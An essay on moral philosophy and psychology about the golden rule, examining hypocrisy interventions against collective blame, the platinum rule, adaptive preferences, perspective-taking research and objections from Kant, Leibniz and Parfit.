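Valdesolo and DeSteno also reported that people extend this leniency to members of their own group, even one formed minutes earlier, but that finding is less secure. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* covers two online experiments in the United States, one with 610 people in newly created groups and the other with 606 Democrats and Republicans. Neither reproduced the original result, though both found group bias. People in the new groups favoured their own side, while Democrats and Republicans marked down the other side.

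### Blaming a group for one person's crime

The best evidence that pointing out a double standard can change people's judgements comes from research on terrorism. Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, asked non-Muslim Americans how responsible Muslims in general were for a particular attack, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had people watch one of eight short videos that might reduce this blame. Some showed Muslims who were friendly or surprising, some gave statistics, and one showed Americans being kind to their Muslim neighbours. Only one video lowered blame significantly. In it, a Muslim woman says that people blame all Muslims for Muslim extremists but don't blame all Christians for Christian ones. A separate group had predicted that this video would have no effect.

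To separate the argument from the rest of the video, the researchers turned it into a set of questions. Participants first rated how responsible they and white Americans were for three massacres by white men, including Dylann Roof's murder of nine black churchgoers in 2015. They then rated how responsible an individual Muslim, such as a bank teller in Jordan called Ahmad, was for the attack on Brussels airport. Finally, they rated how responsible Muslims in general were.

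| What people did first | People compared | Average blame without it | Average blame after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the video | 350 | 30 | 21 |
| Watched the video (repeat) | 389 | 30 | 20 |
| Answered the questions | 305 | 35 | 18 |
| Answered the questions (repeat) | 392 | 34 | 12 |

These are large drops for a task that takes a few minutes, and both methods worked twice. Some of the drop may have other causes. People who have just put a slider near zero several times may leave it there out of habit, or may guess what the researchers want. Thinking about Ahmad might also reduce blame even without any mention of Dylann Roof. But people who answered the questions were also less likely to sign petitions against Muslims and described Muslims in less dehumanizing terms, which slider habit wouldn't explain. Those effects were roughly half the size of the effect on blame.

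The American studies measured only what people thought immediately afterwards. Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020), in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, followed people in Spain for a year, under a plan they had registered in advance. According to Reynolds (2019), in *Simple "hypocrisy intervention" reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism*, average blame was 16 among those who answered the questions and about 44 among those who didn't. The difference was still significant after a month. The researchers say the effects lasted a year, but Reynolds describes only a trend by then, so the one-year result deserves less confidence. Muslim extremists carried out a large attack in Spain during the study, and those who had answered the questions blamed Muslims less for that too.

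The effect was strongest in people who valued consistency, as one would expect if they changed their minds because they noticed the double standard. So the method works least well on people who don't mind being inconsistent, whom Gensler said none of his arguments could persuade.

The test may not carry over easily to other hostile groups. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, argue that hostility between political parties is a form of blame, and that much of it is for attitudes partisans believe most of the other party's members hold, rather than for what a few have done. Such a partisan can apply the same standard to his own party and pass the test, because he believes that few people on his side hold anything so bad. If he is wrong, his mistake is factual, and a survey of the other party's opinions would help him more than a role reversal.

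### Restoring consistency in the wrong direction

Bruneau's participants could have removed the double standard by blaming white Americans for Dylann Roof's attack as much as they blamed Muslims for the Brussels attacks. The order of the questions made this unlikely, because participants had already said that they and their group bore almost no responsibility before they were asked about Muslims. The easy way to be consistent was to say the same about Muslims. Bruneau and colleagues suspect that asking about Muslims first would work less well, because people might feel trapped and become defensive.

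In a 1948 survey, asking about the reversed case first made people more permissive on one question and less permissive on the other. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley (1950) report in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* that only 36 per cent of Americans would let Communist reporters into the United States to report the news as they saw it when interviewers asked about this first. The figure rose to 73 per cent when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Ninety per cent thought Russia should admit American reporters when that question came first, but only 66 per cent did when it came after the one about Communists. Some people who had just refused to admit Communist reporters evened things up by giving up a freedom they would otherwise have claimed for American reporters.

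Philosophers call this levelling down, which means removing an inequality by making the better-treated party worse off. Owen can do it by withdrawing his request for a speed camera and no longer minding the traffic, just as Tom could stop minding Ana's music. Both streets would then be dangerous to cross. To do this, Owen only needs to care a little less about a complaint he seldom acts on, whereas the fanatic needs an ideal.

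People sometimes respond to their own inconsistency by changing the principle instead of their behavior. Bruneau and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers reminded supporters of water conservation that they had wasted water themselves. In one study the participants then used less water, but in another they decided that water restrictions weren't so important. Similarly, in Batson's experiments, self-awareness made people's choices fairer when they had a moral standard in mind before acting. When they didn't, it led them to adjust the standard to fit what they had done, and they acted less morally than before.

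Levelling down can also hurt the person who applies the test. In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines someone too self-effacing to take a holiday or to object when her spouse insults her in public. If she treats others as she is willing to be treated, she'll conclude that her sister shouldn't object to insults either. He prefers to start from concern for people close to us, as Mencius did, and extend it to strangers or back to oneself. A woman who would be indignant on her sister's behalf can then see that she deserves the same concern. But he notes that this method also allows levelling down, since she could become consistent by caring less about her sister.

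Schwitzgebel and his colleagues also have some evidence about which approach moves people to give. They showed each online participant one of 90 arguments for donating to charity, then let them give away some of a $10 bonus. People gave an average of $3.29 after reading one of the eight arguments that asked them to take another perspective and $3.43 after reading one of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. The six arguments that extended concern from people nearby to people far away raised an average of $3.86, against $3.38 for the others. The researchers grouped those six only after seeing the results, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

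Considering the other side can make people act more selfishly, even when they judge more fairly. *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman, 2006) reports four experiments. In one, participants represented fishing groups that shared a shrinking stock of fish. Those who considered the other groups' point of view said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more fish. Thinking about their competitors' view had led them to expect greed, so they took more to avoid losing out. The effect appeared when people were competing but not when they were cooperating.

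After imagining themselves in their rivals' place, these participants predicted what the rivals would do and responded to that prediction, which is closer to reciprocity as exchange than to the golden rule. Under the role-reversal test, they would instead ask whether they would accept a rival taking that many fish, and their own view of a fair share implies that they wouldn't. But someone told to "see it from their side" may easily predict what the other person will do instead of asking that question, especially with money at stake.

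When the test reveals an inconsistency, Owen still has to decide whether to drive more slowly or complain less. His opinion behind the wheel is suspect because he wants to get to the nursery, and his opinion on the pavement may be too, since people who live on a street might want traffic slower than safety requires. He could ask what the limit should be on a similar street in a town where he neither drives nor has a child crossing the road. If he thinks 30 is right there, he has a reason to slow down on Mill Road that doesn't depend on which opinion he would find easier to give up.

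## When the two parties want different things

Owen could safely assume that people on Mill Road dislike speeding cars as much as he does. The role-reversal test is harder to use when the two people like or need different things. George Bernard Shaw made this point in the best-known objection to the golden rule, which appeared in 1903 in a list of maxims attached to his play *Man and Superman*. He advised readers not to treat others as they would like to be treated themselves, because "their tastes may not be the same".

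Gensler illustrates the objection with Colin, who loves broccoli and is cooking dinner for Joan, who hates it. He would be delighted if she served him broccoli, so he serves it to her. In another of Gensler's stories, the same mistake does more serious harm. A monkey sees a fish in the water, thinks how much he would hate to be stuck in there, and pulls it out, though the fish needs the water to live.

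Tapper, who rejects the golden rule for other reasons, thinks critics make too much of such cases, because the objection defeats the rule entirely only if people have no tastes or values in common. He cites a study of records from 60 societies that found support for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's possessions. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Redux* points out that the rule has no content until we know what people want, and suggests assuming a common human nature to fill the gap. That assumption is reasonable for robbery and torture, where even the literal form of the test usually gives the right answer, but it doesn't help Colin decide what to cook.

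### Three replies to Shaw

The same-situation form of the test directly answers Shaw's objection, because it requires Colin to imagine hating broccoli. But Colin could ask why he should use that form instead of the literal one, which is easier and lets him cook what he likes.

The philosopher W. T. Stace gave one reason in *The Concept of Morals* (1937). Colin wants broccoli, but he also wants people who cook for him to consider his tastes, so treating Joan as he wants to be treated means considering hers. The education website Understanding Humanism makes the same point with crisps. Even if I like salt and vinegar, I should buy my friend the flavour she likes, because I would want her to buy me the flavour I like.

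Stace's reply depends on how Colin describes what he wants. If he says "broccoli", Joan gets broccoli, and if he says "food I like", she gets food she likes. If he says "to be treated well", he doesn't know what to buy. Stace picks a sensible description, but the golden rule doesn't require Colin to pick it.

The American philosopher Marcus Singer tried to settle this in 1963 by distinguishing two readings of the rule. Colin could take it to mean that he should do to Joan the particular things he would like her to do to him, or that he should treat her by the same general standards he wants her to follow in treating him. Singer thought only the general reading was defensible. Colin's standard is presumably that hosts should consider their guests' tastes, so he cooks something else.

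Tapper objects to Singer's reading that the golden rule doesn't determine which standards to adopt, and that once we have them we no longer need the rule. The legal scholar Duxbury faces a similar objection, because he defends the rule as a principle of fairness that doesn't depend on what either party desires. Tapper is right that Singer's reading can't produce a standard. It allows a host who thinks guests should eat what they get, and who cheerfully eats tripe at other people's houses, to serve Joan the broccoli she hates. But it doesn't allow Colin to expect Joan to remember that he hates tripe while he refuses to remember what she hates, and people do behave like this.

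Jeffrey Wattles offers a third reply in his book *The Golden Rule* (1996), which is to apply the rule to one's own way of using it. Reinikainen (2005), in *The Golden Rule and the Requirement of Universalizability*, develops the idea and calls it a "meta-test". Applied to the dinner, it goes like this:

1. Colin plans to serve Joan broccoli because he would like someone to serve it to him.
2. He imagines Joan using the golden rule on him in the same way. She loves tripe, so she serves him tripe.
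3. He would object that she ought to have thought about what he likes.
4. So he shouldn't use the rule on her in a way that ignores what she likes.

Gewirth thought we must rewrite the golden rule to avoid absurd results. Reinikainen answers that the ordinary wording is enough, because the meta-test rules out the bad uses. He concludes that the golden rule and universalizability both amount to testing what would be acceptable from the imagined perspective of everyone affected.

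This is the best of the three replies, because it uses the golden rule itself to give Colin a reason to prefer the same-situation form. But it doesn't work on hosts who love being served another host's favourite dish, whatever it is. Such a host has no objection at step 3 and can serve the broccoli with a clear conscience. The original problem then returns, because he and his guest differ in how they want others to handle their tastes. To deal with it, he has to imagine being a guest who dislikes surprises, and that already uses the same-situation form.

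### The platinum rule

It may seem simpler to ignore Colin's wants and tell him to treat Joan as *she* wants to be treated. Karl Popper suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that treating people this way "wherever possible" might improve on the golden rule. Marcus Singer called this the "inversion" of the golden rule, and most people now call it the platinum rule.

It works perfectly for broccoli. Paul Walker, a surgeon, and Ally Walker suggest in Philosophy Now that it may also suit medical decisions such as whether to withdraw life support or attempt drastic surgery, since these depend on what the patient would want rather than what the doctor would want in the patient's place. Ruth would have treated Martin better if she had started from his wishes about bad news.

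But under the platinum rule, Colin's own interests don't count. The Walkers report Peter Singer's point that, taken at face value, the rule would require you to hand over your property or become somebody's slave if the other person wanted that. It also works badly when both parties follow it. If Colin wants Thai food and Joan wants pizza, he must insist on pizza and she on Thai. And if each wants only whatever the other wants, neither can use the rule to decide.

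The rule can also go wrong when Colin loses nothing by doing what Joan wants. Suppose she makes four requests over dinner.

Suppose a woman who stopped drinking a year ago, after nearly losing her job, asks for a glass of wine. Conciliar Post, a Christian website, gives the similar example of an alcoholic who avoids rehab, and adds that any parent would laugh at the idea of treating children the way the children want. Gensler's example is an addict who asks you to steal pills for her. Under his test, you consider how you are now willing to have others respond if you become addicted, and most people are willing to have them refuse.

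She asks for the satay, not knowing it contains peanuts, to which she is allergic. She wants it only because she thinks it is safe, so Colin can tell her about the peanuts and let her choose again. This failure is the easiest to repair, since the platinum rule needs only a clause about what she would want if she knew the facts.

She asks Colin not to invite his neighbour next time, because she doesn't like eating with Poles. More information may not change her mind, and doing as she asks would wrong the neighbour. The platinum rule cannot exclude her request unless we add a principle about which wishes should count.

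A woman who grew up in a house where the men ate first and best may ask for the burnt chop every week. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, a want shaped by how little the person could expect. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. The widows were probably no healthier. They seem to have stopped thinking of their health as something to complain about, so anyone who gave them only what they asked for would have given them very little.

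Gensler's test handles the chop better than the platinum rule does. Colin can imagine having learned as a child to put himself last, and ask whether he is now willing for his friends to give him the burnt chop every week in that situation. He probably isn't. But he might reason the same way about a nun's vow of poverty and conclude that he should talk her out of it. He can't use the test to distinguish stunted wants from wants that are merely unlike his own. A better question is whether the person would keep the want if she had real alternatives and knew about them. Many nuns have had both, while Joan may never have thought that the good chop could be hers. Even so, Colin has reason to offer her the good chop and let her refuse it, rather than overrule her.

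Stace's wording avoids most of these problems. He said that we want others to take our tastes "into account", which isn't the same as wanting them to do whatever we say. Few people, thinking calmly, want to be obeyed when they are drunk, mistaken or spiteful. Tapper notes that Gensler uses the name "Doormat Fallacy" for confusing consideration with obedience. Under Gensler's version of the rule, you may refuse an unreasonable request if you are willing for others to refuse you in similar circumstances. Likewise, according to a review in The Catholic Register, the rule doesn't oblige anyone to beat a masochist who asks for it.

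### Flawed desires

So far the troublesome wants have belonged to the person on the receiving end. The wants of the person applying the test can be just as troublesome, since his willingness to be treated in some way is what lets him pass. Gensler's answer is that the test works only if we don't have "flawed desires". According to Tapper, he describes three ways in which a desire can be flawed:

- it rests on false information;
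- it is psychologically unhealthy, like wanting everyone to hurt you;
- it is immoral, like wanting others to help you do evil.

Flores complained that defenders of the rule find the flaw only by consulting ordinary morality, and his complaint fits some of these better than others. It doesn't apply to false information, since anyone can correct Electra's mistake about electric shocks without taking a view on right and wrong. Psychological health is less clear. We could call a desire unhealthy if the person wishes she didn't have it, or if it would disappear once she recovered from depression, and neither standard involves a moral judgement. But some people who despise themselves think they deserve contempt, and we seem to have to judge that they don't deserve it before we can call their attitude unhealthy.

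The ban on immoral desires is circular if we want the test to tell us what is immoral. Suppose a burglar wants a friend to keep watch for him, and is willing to do the same for the friend. Gensler excludes the burglar's desire because burglary is wrong, but we can use that as a premise only if we know it some other way. We can reduce the circularity by first testing the burglary itself. If the burglar would object to someone burgling his own house, the burglary fails the test and we don't need to consider who keeps watch. This works for ordinary burglars, but not for those who would sincerely accept being burgled.

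Another solution is to define flawed desires without using moral words. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", by which he meant confronting it repeatedly and vividly with all the relevant facts. A man who wants to be a surgeon only because his father pushed him might lose the desire after thinking hard about what surgeons do all day. Brandt's filter removes desires based on mistakes, and some unhealthy ones, without assuming moral conclusions. But it may let cruel desires through, since a cruel man can be well informed. So we have to choose between a filter that assumes some morality and one that lets some bad desires pass. Gensler can accept some assumed morality, but this isn't an option for anyone who wants the test to be a complete guide to right action.

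Tapper thinks even Gensler's full filter allows too much. Suppose I owe you $100. If you owed it to me instead and didn't pay, I wouldn't mind, because I care little about money. My indifference isn't immoral, unhealthy or misinformed, and may even be admirable. So, Tapper says, I needn't repay you under the golden rule.

This objection to Gensler's version skips a step. I also have to imagine needing the money and counting on it, as you do, and I may then find that I object to losing it. If I still don't object, I have passed a consistency check, which doesn't prove that I may keep your money. But Tapper is right that I owe you the money because I borrowed it and promised to pay it back, however relaxed I am about money. I can't cancel that debt out of generosity, as I could if you owed the money to me.

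### Unequal positions

Colin can fix his mistake about broccoli by asking Joan what she eats. A mistake he has no reason to suspect is harder to discover. McCullough reports the charge that looking inward to find out what is right "breeds ethnocentrism" and supports the moral status quo. Political philosophers have made a more careful version of this charge.

Seyla Benhabib argues in *Situating the Self* (1992) that respecting other people includes being willing to reverse perspectives with them and reason from their point of view. She doesn't think we can do this alone. She criticizes John Rawls and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg for having us change places with a "generalized other", a rational person with no particular history. If we strip away everything that makes Joan different from Colin, there is nobody left for him to change places with. He needs to change places with the "concrete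 other", who has a past and needs of her own, and he can't know her unless she gets to speak for herself.

Iris Marion Young, in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), agrees about letting people speak but rejects the reversal. Her objections are that:

- people's histories and social positions differ too much for them to exchange standpoints;
- those who try usually project their own fears and fantasies onto the other person;
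- once they believe they have seen things from the other side, they stop asking questions.

The danger is greatest when a privileged group imagines being a less privileged one, since its members can act on their mistakes. One of her examples is a telephone survey in Oregon, done while the state was deciding which treatments to fund for poor people. By her account, interviewers asked people without disabilities to imagine being blind or using a wheelchair, and most said they would rather be dead. The federal government rejected the state's funding plan in 1992 because it appeared to break the law against disability discrimination.

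Young recommends first assuming that you don't know what it is like to be the other person, then asking and listening. She calls this asymmetrical reciprocity because each person recognizes the other without claiming that the two are interchangeable.

Good evidence supports her worry about projection. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and just over half of those with serious and lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 kidney patients and 49 healthy people record their moods on hand-held devices over a week. The patients, who spent hours at a time attached to a dialysis machine, were in about as good a mood as the healthy group. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be much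 more miserable than the patients were.

Young's conclusion is too strong if it means giving up on reversal altogether. In 1963, as *Understanding the Golden Rule* recounts, President Kennedy asked white Americans to imagine being black and being told that they couldn't vote, eat at most restaurants or send their children to the best public schools. Without knowing what a black American's life felt like from the inside, they could learn the relevant facts, many of which black Americans had been telling them for years, and notice that they would never put up with such treatment. If nobody can compare positions, a weaker group can't tell a stronger one "You wouldn't stand for this yourselves", which is one of the most useful things it can say.

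Whoever applies the test does have to imagine enough of the other person's real situation. In Philosophy Now, the Walkers retell Derek Parfit's case of a white hotel owner who turns away everyone who isn't white, and says he wouldn't mind if black owners turned him away. He has imagined a few hotels refusing him in a world where most would accept him. To be in his rejected guests' position, he would have to be turned away almost everywhere. He could work that out by himself, but he would learn more, and sooner, by asking one of them about a recent trip.

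But listening doesn't settle what to do. Once Joan has told Colin exactly what she wants, he still has to decide whether to pour the wine. He can then ask whether he would accept the same answer from her, which is a better question now that he knows what she wants.

### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even careful, well-informed people can't imagine some experiences in advance. If you have never eaten durian, an Asian fruit, you can't learn its taste from a description. Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if you can only learn what it is like by having it, and *personally* transformative if it changes what you care about. Having a first child can be both. Childless people who try to decide whether to have a child by imagining life as a parent can't imagine it properly, and they may also be relying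 on preferences that parenthood will change.

Paul is writing about choices over one's own future, but the same difficulty arises when we imagine being in someone else's position. A childless manager considers whether to let a new father leave early. He imagines having a baby at home, decides that he would happily stay until six, and says no. He has relied on his own idea of what having a baby is like, and judged it by his preferences as a childless man.

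The manager can't know what it is like to be the father, but the father can tell him how much leaving early matters. Many people who have never had a kidney stone know from other people's reports that it is dreadful. Paul's argument is a serious problem for someone who relies on imagination alone, but a much smaller one for someone who treats the other person's report as evidence.

Having been through the same thing may also help less than people suppose. In *Giving Birth to Empathy* (2010), Sara Hodges and colleagues showed videos of new mothers to other new mothers, women pregnant with their first child, and women who had never been pregnant. Viewers who had recently given birth felt more concern for the mothers in the videos but were hardly any better at working out what those mothers had been thinking.

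### Imagining compared with asking

"Put yourself in her place" could mean imagining how *you* would feel there or how *she* feels. C. Daniel Batson, Shannon Early and Giovanni Salvarani compared the two in *Perspective Taking* (1997). Students listened to what they believed was a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The researchers told a third of them to stay objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they would feel in her situation. Students who imagined her feelings felt empathy, meaning warmth and compassion towards her. Those who imagined themselves in her situation did too, but they also felt distressed.

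The difference matters because earlier experiments had linked distress with a wish to relieve one's own discomfort, which people can do by helping or by walking away. Asking "How would you like it?" prompts people to imagine how they themselves would feel. This evidence suggests that doing so does make them care, though some may care mainly about relieving their own discomfort.

None of this shows whether either kind of imagining helps people judge more accurately what someone else thinks or wants. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They asked participants to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, or predict which activities their spouse would enjoy, and told only some of them to take the other person's perspective first. Most people asked beforehand expected perspective-taking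 to improve accuracy. It didn't do so consistently, and if anything it slightly reduced accuracy overall, though it sometimes made participants more confident.

The instruction made people rely less on their own reactions, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. If Colin knows nothing about Joan, the fact that he likes a dish is some evidence that she will, because people have a good deal in common. When he tries to think like Joan, he may replace that evidence with a stereotype about women of her age. Stephen Hoch had found something similar in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (1987), where many people predicting others' opinions would have done better if they had relied more on their own. This is a modest point in favour of the literal form, since asking "what would I want?" is not a bad way to guess what a stranger wants.

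In their final experiment, Eyal, Steffel and Epley compared perspective-taking with talking to the other person, which they call perspective-*getting*. Only conversation made people more accurate. All 25 experiments come from one team, and most used tests that gave people very little to go on, such as a photograph of a face. They leave open whether imagination helps someone who has already gathered the facts, but they show that it can't replace gathering them, which supports Young's advice and the order of Gensler's four steps.

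People seem to ask others what they want less often than they should. Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn (2011), in *Give Them What They Want*, found across five studies that people appreciated gifts they had requested more than gifts they hadn't. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both kinds equally. Presumably many givers think a surprise shows more thought, which is what Colin would say about the broccoli.

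Asking in general terms may not be enough either. When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, pooled 16 studies of such guesses, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other stand-ins. The stand-ins predicted the patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand did no better. One possible reason is that these discussions tend to be vague. A husband who knows that his wife "wouldn't want to be a burden" still doesn't know whether she would accept a feeding tube for a month. Another reason is that stand-ins' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients', as Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in *Projection in Surrogate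 Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001).

Sometimes you can't ask whether someone wants to know something without giving it away. The Walkers repeat an example from the philosopher Michael Sandel, in which your brother has died in an accident and your frail mother asks for news of him. You would want to be told, but she might not, and asking her whether she wants to know if he is dead would suggest that he is. You have to rely on what she has said and done before, and on what people in her position usually want. What people usually want can be good evidence. William Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that assuming elderly patients would make the most common choice about life-sustaining treatment predicted their wishes as well as the people those patients had chosen to decide for them.

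## When the two parties hold unequal roles

Suppose a judge, Helen, is about to sentence Leon for burgling the home of Mr Doyle, an old man who hasn't slept well since. Leon wants to go home. In his place Helen would want the same, so the role-reversal test seems to require her to let him go. Finding out more about Leon's wishes won't help, because she already understands them. The problem is that her job requires her to do something to him that nobody would want.

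Immanuel Kant used the example of a criminal and a judge in 1785, in a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. He had just argued that a lying promise is wrong because the person deceived can't possibly agree to it. That argument sounds rather like the golden rule, and in the footnote Kant warns readers not to confuse the two. He calls the rule "trivial" and denies that it can be a universal law, for three reasons. It gives us no duties to ourselves. It gives us no duty to help others, since many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. And it can't support what we strictly owe one another, since "the criminal would argue on this ground against the judges who punish him", in the translation that *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* (2012) quotes.

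That commentary points out that Kant cites only the negative form of the rule, and suggests that his objections may not apply to the positive form. But they seem to apply to both. Helen would not want a judge to jail her and would want a judge to pardon her, so Leon can appeal to either wish. And neither form requires someone who wants no help from others to help them.

### Duties to oneself, and the man who wants no help

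Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their talents. If a gifted pianist stops practising out of laziness, the only person he lets down may be himself, and he can't swap places with himself, so the test can't show what he did wrong. This objection defeats the claim that the test covers all of morality, but it matters little to someone who uses the test only to judge how people treat each other. It is also debatable whether there are any duties to oneself. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that there aren't, because anyone who owes something to himself can release himself from the obligation whenever he likes.

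Derek Parfit saw a different problem. If the rule covers only how we treat others, it seems to always put them ahead of us. According to *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality*, his remedy was to include yourself among the people whose positions you imagine. This would help someone who always puts herself last, but it wouldn't obviously require the pianist to resume playing.

Kant's second objection is harder to answer. Walter is rich, healthy and proud of never having asked anyone for anything. He sees his neighbour lying on an icy path with a broken hip, and walks past. When someone asks how he would like to be left there himself, he says he would happily go without help for the rest of his life.

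In the same-situation form of the test, Walter has to imagine lying on the ice himself, with the neighbour's broken hip and wish for somebody to stop. He may then notice that he made his offer when he was uninjured. But if he is proud enough, he could still stand by it, like Mackie's rich man who would rather die than live on charity.

Kant's own test has the same difficulty. Under his Formula of Universal Law, acting on a policy is wrong unless you could rationally will that everyone act on it. Kant says that a man who never helps anyone fails this test, because he might one day need help himself, and by his own law nobody would give it. Parfit replied, in a draft of the book that became *On What Matters* (2011), that some people might never want help, and they would pass. Kant's defenders can answer that human beings are so vulnerable that willing such a world would be irrational. But then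 defenders of the golden rule can say the same about Walter, so Parfit revised the rule to say that we ought to treat others as we would *rationally* choose that they treat us.

The comparison with Kant is fair, but the amended rule depends on a disputed view about reasons. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) holds that our reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting, not from our desires. On this view, Walter has a strong reason to want help with a broken hip, however proud he is. Other philosophers, including John Rawls, think that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want after careful and informed thought. On their view, Walter might rationally prefer to lie there. Parfit's rule also requires Walter to work out what he would have good reason to accept, rather than what he would accept, and he could get this wrong without being inconsistent.

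### The judge and the convict

In his unfinished *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* (about 1702–3), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered the third objection about eighty years before Kant made it. He was arguing against Thomas Hobbes, who had based justice on a ruler's commands. Leibniz thought that justice was as independent of anyone's will as arithmetic, and that we find the right standpoint for judging it by putting ourselves in another person's place.

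Priarolo (2017), in *"La place d'autruy". Perspectivism and Justice in Leibniz*, quotes Leibniz's reply to the criminal who uses this rule to claim a pardon. The judge must take the place of the criminal and of everyone with an interest in seeing the crime punished. "The balance of good" then decides the case, with a lesser evil counting as a good. So Helen must also imagine being Mr Doyle, his neighbours, and the people Leon might burgle next. Priarolo takes Leibniz to mean that the judge should end up with no particular person's point of view, but with one as close to God's as she can get.

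This is a good answer to Leon, who has no reason for stopping at his own position except that it is his. But it makes his punishment depend on how much other people gain from it. Suppose Mr Doyle has died and Leon is now too frail to climb through a window. The balance might then favour releasing him, though he is just as guilty as before. If the town is frightened and wants to see somebody in prison, the balance might even favour jailing an innocent man. (How to weigh the positions of many people against each other is a problem in its own right.)

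Parfit's answer is close to Leibniz's. He thinks Kant was attacking a rule that has the judge imagine only *this* person's position, and he agrees that we should reject it. He instead asks how we would rationally choose to be treated if we were going to be in the positions of all the people affected, and were relevantly like them. Parfit acknowledges an objection Rawls made to this kind of exercise. If Helen imagines living all these lives, she may treat Leon's two years in prison and Mr Doyle's better sleep as a harm and a benefit to one person, when in fact Leon suffers all of the harm and gets none of the benefit.

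Helen can also answer Leon without adding anything up. A questioner on the website AskPhilosophers, to whom Cassidy (2011) replied, thought the golden rule could allow punishment only if people were enthusiastic about punishing themselves. The questioner said that people at most recognize that a system of rules requires their punishment and perhaps has a point. But that recognition may be enough for consent in Gensler's sense, which requires only that Helen not object to the sentence.

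So Helen asks whether she now objects to the idea of a judge sentencing her to two years in prison if she had knowingly broken into an old man's house. She would hate going to prison, but she may well think the judge would not be wronging her. She would object strongly if the sentence were twenty years or if she were innocent. Asking what she would *want* gives the same answer in all three cases, because she would never want to go to prison.

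Leon can't easily use the golden rule in his defence either, because he broke it when he climbed through Mr Doyle's window. Reinikainen suggests applying the rule to our own use of it, so we could ask whether Leon would accept the same defence from someone who had burgled him. He might say yes to stay out of prison. Helen needn't believe him, and even if she did, her own answer wouldn't change.

However, Helen's answer depends on her opinion that two years is a fair sentence for burglary and twenty isn't, and she didn't get that opinion from the test.

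### Where the test does better than Kant's formula

Parfit concluded in *On What Matters* that "Kant's contempt for the Golden Rule is not justified", a line that Tapper quotes. He thought the golden rule works better than Kant's Formula of Universal Law in some unequal relationships. With Kant's formula we ask "What if everyone did that?", and with the golden rule we ask "What if they did that to me?" The two questions can have different answers when one group has power over another.

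Parfit imagines a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who uses Kant's formula to defend turning black guests away. The owner could will that every hotel owner do the same, because they all did so already and it did not disadvantage him. Many slave-owners could have willed that slavery continue, and that everyone, including slaves, believe it was right. Parfit argues that they could not have willed this if they had supposed that they were going to be slaves. He makes the same argument about men who treat women as inferior. He criticizes only this formula, and grants that much else in Kant's ethics condemns such people.

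Kant's defenders can try describing the act more generally. *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* suggests describing it as a policy of exploiting other people's particular weaknesses in order to master them, and argues that anyone who adopted this policy would suffer if everyone else did too. Parfit had considered similar redescriptions and thought many would fail. Suppose a rich man's policy is to give nothing to people whose financial position is the opposite of his. He can happily let the poor follow the same policy, since they have nothing to give him.

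The broader description is harder to dismiss, because a slave-owner may one day be old and at the mercy of his sons. But he might accept that risk, and in any case his prospects in old age have little to do with what is wrong with owning slaves. Role reversal addresses that wrong more directly, because he has to consider being treated as he treats the people he owns.

### Teachers, parents and children

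Cassidy was also asked about a teacher whose student has worked hard but not learned the material. As a student, the teacher would have wanted a bare pass for that much effort, so it seems he should give one. Cassidy replies that the teacher should ask which he would hate more, failing now with another chance to learn, or being unable to find work later because he can't read or write. He would hate the second more, so he should fail the student. She may disagree because, unlike the teacher, she hasn't yet seen how school leads to work.

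This is a reasonable answer for a child who is learning to read. It doesn't cover a student nurse who can't calculate drug doses and has a job waiting in her uncle's office, where she will never have to. A pass might do her no harm. The teacher still shouldn't give it to her, because hospitals would take it to mean that she can do the calculations, and she might change her mind about the office. He could follow Leibniz and imagine being one of her patients. Or he could imagine being a student who couldn't do the calculations, and ask whether he would have any complaint about a failing mark. He would probably be disappointed, but he wouldn't think that his teacher had cheated him.

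Pogge (2011), a political philosopher, gives two sillier examples. Must a mother suck at her infant son's breast because she wants him to suck at hers? Must a greedy teenager make a will in favour of his rich aunt because he would like her to make one in favour of him? These conclusions are absurd because they copy the act but ignore the difference between the two people's situations. In her son's position, the mother would want milk, so she should feed him. In his aunt's position, the teenager would have little use for a teenager's savings.

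The aunt's own case is more difficult. If she were her nephew, she would love to inherit the house, so on the "want" reading she must leave it to him. Pogge asks whether we are obliged to do for others every kindness that we would like them to do for us. Surely we aren't, and the consent reading avoids this result because the aunt, as a nephew, would have no grievance if the house went to somebody else.

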